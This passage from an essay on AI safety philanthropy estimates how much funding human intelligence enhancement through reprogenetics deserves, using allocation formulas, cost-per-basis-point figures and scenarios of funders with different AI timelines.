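Benson-Tilsen would like tests that can distinguish a real increase in intelligence from better mood, more hours awake or practice at the test. Such tests would be inexpensive and could help with every kind of method for enhancing adults. Experiments on adults mostly have to happen one after another, so if, to take made-up figures, a method needed twelve rounds and a better test took three months off each, the method would arrive three years sooner. A company selling to infertile couples has no use for such a test, so it has no reason to fund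 one.

He also lists work on governance, misuse, fraud and fair access, as well as conferences, public discussion and fundraising. He suspects that most social questions are hard to study productively until the technology is closer. But some of this work can't wait, because a backlash could come years before the first birth. Asking disability groups or regulators what worries them also costs little.

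In the earlier example, a year's head start was worth at most $12 million, so a $3 million round would have to save three months to pay for itself. If alignment fails mainly because nobody can trust AI, a year is worth at most $2.4 million and the round would have to save 15 months, which is a lot to expect from a few small grants. The $106,502 for the Berkeley Genomics Project would have to save only about three days in the first case and 16 in the second. One good introduction between two laboratories might save that much time.

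### How many teams could use the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants averaging about $390,000 in its main 2025 round and $550,000 in its main 2026 round. Three million dollars would pay for roughly five to eight grants of those sizes, or four or five as large as Ovelle's.

Laboratory teams cost more than policy groups. If a small one costs $1 million a year, and each of Benson-Tilsen's five areas of reprogenetics had two or three capable, willing teams, the field could use $10–15 million a year. This is a guess, and probably describes the field after several years of growth. For now, $3–5 million seems more realistic, because the work is controversial, people with the right skills have other career options, and Benson-Tilsen says he has a high bar and is unlikely to recommend applicants he hasn't spoken to.

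This makes building everything now even less attractive than in the previous calculation. At $10–15 million a year, spending $100 million sensibly would take about seven to ten years. If the funder tried to do it in three, much of the money would go to weaker teams or to higher salaries for the few people who already do this work. Long monkey studies are an exception because they are expensive but don't need many more specialists.

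More money might attract more teams. The end of Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio suggests that some people were willing to work on embryo editing but ran short of funds, though internal conflict also contributed, and more money can't fix that. The fund can already test quickly whether good applicants are waiting, because about 40 people each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants outside its main rounds. Ovelle received $305,000 this way.

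### What companies will probably leave undone

Companies will pay for whatever gets a product to customers, which can divert even research on lab-made eggs and sperm from reproduction. The Wyss Institute names male contraceptives and tests of whether new drugs harm fertility as the near-term uses of the method that Ovelle's chief scientist is developing. Both are worthwhile and could earn money sooner than helping people have babies, but neither requires making a healthy egg.

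Companies are likely to neglect long monkey studies as well as repeated selection. A company that paid for such a study would help its competitors as much as itself, because everyone could read the result. Independent tests of genetic scores have the same problem, and a company may prefer not to know that its score works badly. Parents also have little reason to pay for roadmaps towards a technology that will arrive after they have had their children.

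The Manifund page for the Berkeley Genomics Project lists two related ways the project could fail: little philanthropic money may be available, and commercially viable projects may be unable to reach the goal.

### Whether the market would deliver it anyway

Some investors want more than disease prevention. Armstrong has described a clinic that would combine lab-made eggs, embryo selection, editing and artificial wombs. Altman wrote in 2017 that genetic enhancement is going to happen. If they are right about demand, donors could leave most of the work to companies.

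The companies promise to stop at disease. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she would not take them at their word. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, says that their sole purpose is "baby improvement". Both critics mean this as a warning, but their view is also the best argument that philanthropy is unnecessary, because if the companies secretly want to raise intelligence, private money is already paying for it. The funding gap remains if the companies mean what they say.

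Bootstrap Bio's failure suggests that the gap is real. Its founders said openly that they wanted to modify intelligence, partly so that more people could work on controlling AI. One of them told Mother Jones that the company closed for lack of funding, whereas Preventive, which promises to work only on disease, raised $30 million. Two companies are weak evidence, especially as Bootstrap had other problems, but investors who wanted to back enhancement directly did have the chance.

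Demand for a milder product looks much stronger. Once clinics can make eggs cheaply, parents could choose among a thousand embryos, and selecting with today's polygenic scores would add about 12 IQ points. Companies could sell this without further breakthroughs in selection. Repeated selection, which is expected to add 50 points, would require more safety research and interest fewer customers, but the market might still be large enough. Benson-Tilsen estimates that 30% of the public supports using reprogenetics to raise intelligence, which would mean millions of potential customers, and a company would need only one country to permit it. Companies may therefore develop strong enhancement eventually, and philanthropy would mostly affect when it arrives.

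A donor should discount each grant by the chance that an investor would have paid for the same work at the same time. If that chance were 80% for growing eggs and 20% for repeated selection, a $3 million grant would add, in expectation, $600,000 of work on eggs or $2.4 million of work on repeated selection. A grant could add more than its own amount if its results persuade investors to join.

The discount isn't enough by itself, because strong enhancement needs every part to be ready. If companies finish lab-made eggs in 2035 but repeated selection would take until 2040 without help, grants for repeated selection could save up to five years. Speeding up selection by more than five years wouldn't help, because the eggs wouldn't be ready. If the eggs took until 2045, paying to finish selection in 2035 instead of 2040 would save no time.

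A donor can't observe what investors would have done, but can ask applicants which investors turned them down and why. If investors found the science weak, the donor has reason to hesitate too. If they liked the science but saw no product within ten years, companies will probably leave the project undone.

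## Setting the share of the budget

A donor who has found work that companies won't do still has to decide how much to spend on it. Enhancement now gets about 0.16% of AI safety philanthropy. To judge whether that is too little, the donor needs a rule for dividing money between approaches and an estimate of what more money would achieve in each.

### Why a philanthropist diversifies

Investors spread their money over many assets because losing all of it would hurt more than doubling it would help. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued that donors don't have this reason to diversify, because nothing like bankruptcy happens to a donor whose grants achieve nothing. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible should therefore accept a high chance of failure if the possible benefit is large enough.

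This makes the word "hedge" slightly misleading. A homeowner will pay more for fire insurance than the average payout because it removes a risk. A donor trying to prevent as much catastrophe as possible should judge enhancement by how many basis points of risk it is expected to remove, and shouldn't pay extra just because it helps when other plans fail.

Donors still have a reason to diversify because returns diminish. Karnofsky's rough guess was that giving ten times as much to one cause does only about twice as much good. Suppose a donor has $10 million and ten causes, and $1 million does 5 units of good in the best cause and 1 unit in each of the others. Under Karnofsky's guess, putting all the money into the best cause does 10 units of good, while splitting it evenly does 14. If the best cause were more than nine times as good as each of the others, concentrating the money would do more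 good than an even split, though giving a small amount to the other causes might still be worthwhile.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* gives a separate reason for dividing a budget. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual assumptions that makes one kind of giving look best. For example, campaigns for farm animals may do far more good per dollar than health programmes if the suffering of chickens matters even a little, but no good if it doesn't matter. Coefficient Giving doubts that anyone can put such views on a common scale, so it funds the kind of giving favoured by each worldview it finds plausible. It admits this is philosophically controversial, and thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area.

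That argument gives little support for funding enhancement as a hedge. Supporters of enhancement and other AI safety donors want to prevent the same catastrophe, and they disagree mostly about facts, such as when advanced AI will arrive. They can compare their projects by how many basis points each would take off the risk of that catastrophe.

It applies better to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's hope of keeping humans competitive with AI, a different goal with different competing options. A commenter on *New cause area* says the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that fights lead poisoning, can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. Benson-Tilsen calls that fantastic if true, but he mainly wants to increase the number of extremely intelligent people, which removing lead would not do.

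Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should also support the others' causes until returns there diminish. If his guess about returns is right, a funder who gave up 1% of a budget would lose only about 0.3% of the good it does. A large funder who expects AGI soon could therefore support a long-term project, out of respect for people who expect AGI later, and lose little impact. But the same reasoning supports funding many minority views, so enhancement would have to compete with those other causes for money.

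### The allocation rule

A donor should divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each approach does equal good. If one approach's last dollar does more good than another's, the donor should move money to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used software that follows a similar rule. The fund's recommenders estimate how valuable an applicant's first dollar is and how quickly the value of further dollars falls, and the software then allocates the money $1,000 at a time to the best remaining use.

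The rule gives a simple formula if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Let *x* be spending on enhancement, *y* spending on all other safety work and *B* the total. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how much good each doubling does:

good = *a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*, where *x* + *y* = *B*

One more dollar adds *a*/*x* if it goes to enhancement and *b*/*y* if it goes to other work. Setting these equal gives *y* = *bx*/*a*. Since *x* and *y* add up to *B*,

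*x* / *B* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With more than two approaches, each one's share is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients.

Doubling spending on enhancement adds *a* ln 2, and doubling all other safety spending adds *b* ln 2. A share of 0.16% is therefore optimal only if *b*/*a* is 99.84/0.16, or 624, which means that doubling all other safety spending would do about 600 times as much good as doubling enhancement spending. This ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because doubling the rest would also cost about 600 times as much, roughly $1.85 billion instead of $3 million.

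### Other return curves, minimum scale and limited capacity

Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns in a field with many different problems. If some problems are thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average, each doubling of resources solves a new batch of problems with about the same total benefit as the last. He warns that this may not hold near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields where some discoveries matter far more than others.

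The logarithmic curve fits the rest of AI safety much better than it fits enhancement, which is still at an early stage and depends for much of its value on solving all of a few problems.

Other curves can give very different shares. If good grows in proportion to spending raised to the power *p*, the ratio of enhancement spending to other spending should be (*a*/*b*)^(1/(1 − *p*)). Karnofsky's guess corresponds to a *p* of about 0.3. Suppose that any given amount of money does 100 times as much good in other safety work as in enhancement:

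| How returns diminish | Best share for enhancement |
|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 1% |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 0.14% |
| Four times the money does twice the good | 0.01% |
| Not at all | 0 |

A donor who knows only that other safety work is 100 times better can't tell whether enhancement should get 1% or nothing. The comparison behind the 600 is more robust. If today's division is right, then on any smooth curve, raising other safety spending by 1% does about 600 times as much good as raising enhancement spending by 1%. The same ratio holds for doubling each budget, as long as both curves have the same shape.

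The curves also change over time. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that giving much more than tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause like AI risk would bring sharply diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving plans to keep increasing its spending while it finds good opportunities. Its biosecurity spending is additional, which supports using the full $1.85 billion when calculating enhancement's share.

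On a logarithmic curve the first dollar is infinitely valuable, so the formula never recommends a share of zero. But a small laboratory team costs about $1 million a year, and $20,000 won't buy a fiftieth of its results. Suppose that spending less than a minimum *F* achieves nothing, and that spending a larger amount *x* does *a* ln(*x*/*F*) of good. If a dollar does λ of good elsewhere, the best amount to spend is *a*/λ, but funding anything is worthwhile only if that amount is more than *e* (about 2.7) times *F*. With a minimum of $1 million, the field should spend either nothing or at least $2.7 million a year. The planned enhancement round is just above that threshold.

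The field's capacity to use money also limits the share. The $3–5 million a year that it can probably use now is 0.16% to 0.27% of AI safety philanthropy, and the $10–15 million it might use later is about 0.5% to 0.8%. Even if the formula gave 5%, donors would have to hold most of that money until there were enough good teams to spend it.

### What a basis point costs

Bringing enhancement forward by five years was worth about 6 basis points. If $50 million buys those five years, each basis point costs about $8 million. If it buys only one year, each costs about $42 million, and if it buys no time, the money is wasted. These costs would double if the full programme cost $100 million, as in the earlier example.

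The 6 basis points also depend on why alignment fails and on whether somebody else might make AI safe first. In millions of dollars per basis point:

| Assumption | $50 million buys five years | $50 million buys one year |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails mainly because AI is weak | 4.5 | 23 |
| Main estimate | 8 | 42 |
| Someone else may make AI safe first | 25 | 125 |
| Alignment fails mainly because nobody can trust AI | 38 | 190 |

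A donor who is unsure how much time the money will save should average the basis points, not the cost per basis point. If five years, one year and none are equally likely, the expected saving is two years. On the main estimate, two years are worth 2.4 basis points, at about $21 million each.

Published cost-effectiveness bars for work on existential risk vary widely. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) proposes funding projects that cost about $100 million per basis point of existential risk reduced, or up to $300 million if they are urgent. At about $1 billion per basis point, its writer would lean against funding a project but still support research and seed grants. In 2022, the writer called these numbers off-the-cuff and worried that people would base large decisions on them. The numbers also cover every existential risk, and they apply to "resilient" estimates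 of the benefit, whereas the estimate of 6 basis points is not resilient.

A commenter on *Thresholds 1*, which discusses what counts as good value in work for the long-term future, suggests a far lower price. The commenter thinks work to slow AI down is badly neglected and could easily reduce risk at $1 million per basis point. A few early grants might achieve that. But if all $1.85 billion of this year's AI safety giving did as well, it would lower the risk by 18.5 percentage points in one year, nearly all of the 20% risk that Benson-Tilsen expects by 2050. Prices of $10 million and $100 million per basis point both seem possible for a whole field, and would mean reductions of 1.85 and 0.185 points.

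At $8 million per basis point, enhancement is well below the $100 million bar. But the bar is the most a donor should pay, and another use of the money may be cheaper. The low price also doesn't justify spending all $50 million now, since seeding the field first was the better strategy in the earlier example.

These prices let us convert the ratio of 600 into how much sooner extra spending would have to deliver enhancement for today's share to be right. If other safety work costs $100 million per basis point at the margin, and returns are logarithmic, doubling spending on it for a year would remove about 13 basis points of risk. Today's share is right if doubling the $3 million for enhancement removes a six-hundredth as much, or about 0.02 basis points. On the main estimate, bringing enhancement forward by six days would achieve that. If other safety work costs $10 million per basis point,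 the extra $3 million would have to bring enhancement forward by about two months.

If $50 million saves five years, $3 million would save nearly four months, and today's share would be too low whether other safety work costs $10 million or $100 million per basis point. If $50 million saves one year, $3 million would save about three weeks. Today's share would then be too low if other safety work costs $100 million per basis point, and too high if it costs $10 million. A larger share is therefore justified only if money speeds up the biology efficiently or other safety work has become expensive.

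### Three funders

Three funders with different beliefs about AI can apply this procedure. One is 99% sure that AI will bring catastrophe or lasting safety within five years. Another expects decades of danger. The third thinks these two futures are equally likely.

Enhancement can't help in the five-year future, since no strongly enhanced child would even be born in time. In the slow future, with a hazard of 3% a year, five years' acceleration in tsvibt's model was worth 1.1 percentage points after allowing for other solutions, or 11 basis points after the usual discounts. Each funder multiplies the 11 by the chance of the slow future. In the rows for shares, the lower figure assumes that $50 million buys one year and the higher figure assumes five:

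| | Within five years | Evenly split | Decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the slow future | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| Basis points from five years' acceleration | 0.1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Cost per basis point if $50 million buys five years | $450 million | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| Cost per basis point if it buys one year | $2.3 billion | $45 million | $23 million |
| Share if other work costs $10 million per basis point | 0.001–0.005% | 0.05–0.26% | 0.1–0.5% |
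| Share if other work costs $100 million per basis point | 0.01–0.05% | 0.5–2.5% | 1–5% |
| **Reasonable portfolio weight** | **0** | **0.15–0.5%** | **0.3–0.8%** |

The last row gives the share that each funder should want for the whole field. It is a judgement that takes into account the minimum scale and the field's capacity.

For a funder who expects an outcome within five years, even the highest share would give enhancement less than $1 million a year, which is too little for one laboratory team. This funder should spend the money directly on AI, and soon. Coefficient Giving notes that organisations need time to hire and expand, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. But giving enhancement nothing depends on the funder being very confident that the outcome will come that soon. If the funder gave the slow future a 5% chance, the shares for enhancement would be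 five times as high, up to 0.25%.

A very rich funder with this belief might not be able to spend all their money well in five years. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* predicts a greater shortage of talent than of money if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. But the funder can save the surplus instead of spending it on enhancement now. If five years pass without a catastrophe or a solution, they will know much more about how to use it.

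The funder who expects AI to take decades has the strongest case for funding enhancement, but can't spend most of the money yet. A share of 0.8% would be about $15 million a year, at least three times what the field can use today. Forethought also expects fewer great opportunities to reduce takeover risk if AI comes late, because governments and other donors will have taken many of them. That would make other safety work more expensive per basis point of risk reduced and increase enhancement's share. But the share would be a fifth as large if alignment fails in 10% of slow futures instead of half. If other safety work were also cheap, the right share would be zero.

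A funder who gives the slow future a 50% chance benefits half as much from enhancement as one who expects decades, so the formula gives that funder about half the share. A 50% chance of the slow future is therefore no reason to spend half the budget on it. Enhancement is still worth funding, since $9 million per basis point compares well with most of the published bars. At today's scale, both funders would do almost the same thing and fund enhancement up to the field's present capacity.

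Coefficient Giving divides its attention similarly. Most of its AI teams hedge across timelines, and one plans for transformative AI within a few years. Forethought's analysis also supports some patience. Forethought finds that money for reducing takeover risk probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in the later part of the next two to ten years. This doesn't strengthen the case for enhancement much, though, because even in Forethought's longest scenario AI research is fully automated by 2045, before the first enhanced researchers would be ready on the middle timeline.

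### Whether the neglect is a mistake

Benson-Tilsen argues that donors who each act reasonably can together divide their money badly between areas. Nobody can study every area, so a donor who correctly believes that one area is more important will concentrate on it. If all donors do this without checking what the others fund, the less important area gets nothing, even when its first few million dollars would do more good than the same amount given to an area that already has a billion.

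Suppose a hundred donors have $10 million each, and the best division of their $1 billion gives 1% to enhancement. If each donor gives everything to the area they correctly judge to be better, enhancement gets nothing. Each could instead give 1% to enhancement, but that would mean a hundred separate gifts of $100,000. It would be simpler for one donor to specialise in enhancement and the other 99 to ignore it.

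Benson-Tilsen also says that nobody has written down the overall portfolio in one place. Manifund's bulletin partly does this, but it lists money by funder rather than by approach, so a donor still can't see how much goes to pausing AI, for example, or to making it trustworthy.

He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd accelerating enhancement. With logarithmic returns, the 3rd person does more good than the 3,000th unless doubling the AI safety workforce is worth at least 1,000 times as much as doubling the enhancement workforce. This is a version of the ratio test, so being third isn't enough by itself to make enhancement the better choice.

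An area may also be neglected for good reason. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, Benson-Tilsen himself writes that neglected work in this area may be unpromising because it is hard. He also says funders have told him that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to matter, and he thinks it matters a lot whether they mean a 90% or a 40% chance within 20 years. In the three-funder model, if all the remaining probability goes to the slow future, a funder who means 40% gives that future a 60% chance instead of 10%, and should want six times the share.

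Limited staff time is another good reason for a large funder to skip small grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that donors hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. Its writer was recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams and had a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving also calls staff time its main constraint. A $500,000 grant in an unfamiliar part of biology could take as long to investigate as the $160 million it recently approved for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. A large funder may therefore be right to skip the smaller grant even if the money would do more good there.

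Reputational damage from the controversy also falls mainly on large funders. Suppose a funder with $1 billion of other safety grants adds $3 million for enhancement, and agrees with the evenly split funder that $50 million buys five years. If other work costs $10 million per basis point, the move gains about 0.03 basis points, which would be wiped out if the controversy made the other grants 0.03% less effective. At $100 million per basis point, the other grants would have to become about 3% less effective to cancel the gain.

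Staff time and reputation are reasons for some donors to leave enhancement to others, but not for the whole field to spend nothing. The argument that enhancement would take too long applies to everyone, but it justifies spending nothing only for people who are almost certain that AI timelines are short. A reader of *New cause area* raised several of these objections, including that working directly on alignment seemed more tractable, and still thought enhancement could deserve some money as a "secondary strategy".

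Refusals from thirteen funders would be strong evidence against the area if each had studied the biology, but little more than one opinion if most had relied on the same few AI forecasts or on each other. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen offers to pay an expert in genetics or stem cell biology, chosen by a sceptic, to criticise his technical claims. He has had some partial reviews but isn't fully satisfied with them. A funder could commission a complete review for much less than the cost of a laboratory grant, and it would be better evidence about the area than the amount other donors have given.

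### One donor's next grant

The share of its budget that a donor should give depends on how much of the field's target is still unfunded, so it can differ from the field's percentage. Suppose the field should spend 0.25% of its $1.85 billion on enhancement, or about $4.6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round provides $3 million. The remaining gap is $1.6 million. A donor with $2 million a year could reasonably give most of it to enhancement, while a donor with $1 billion should give at most $1.6 million, or 0.16% of its budget. Once somebody has filled the gap, both should give any further money to something else.

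Jaan Tallinn already gives a far larger share of his funding to enhancement than the field does on average. According to Manifund, he is paying $34.1 million of the fund's main 2026 round. If the enhancement round gives $3 million, that will be about 8% of his contributions to the two rounds, around fifty times the field's share. This can be reasonable even for someone who thinks the field as a whole should spend well under 1% on enhancement, because so few others are contributing.

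A second donor might partly replace Tallinn's money. If his fund would otherwise have covered half the cost of the same projects, a $1 million gift adds only $500,000 to enhancement. The other $500,000 stays with Tallinn, who may spend it on AI safety. The gift is still useful, but it shifts the portfolio toward enhancement by only half as much as the donor intended.

For most donors, the next step is therefore to see which projects the enhancement round funds and which good ones it leaves out. If the round reaches $5 million, it will have filled the gap in the example. If it gives only $2 million because few applicants were good enough, a donor could do more by helping someone start a new project than by offering more money to the same applicants.
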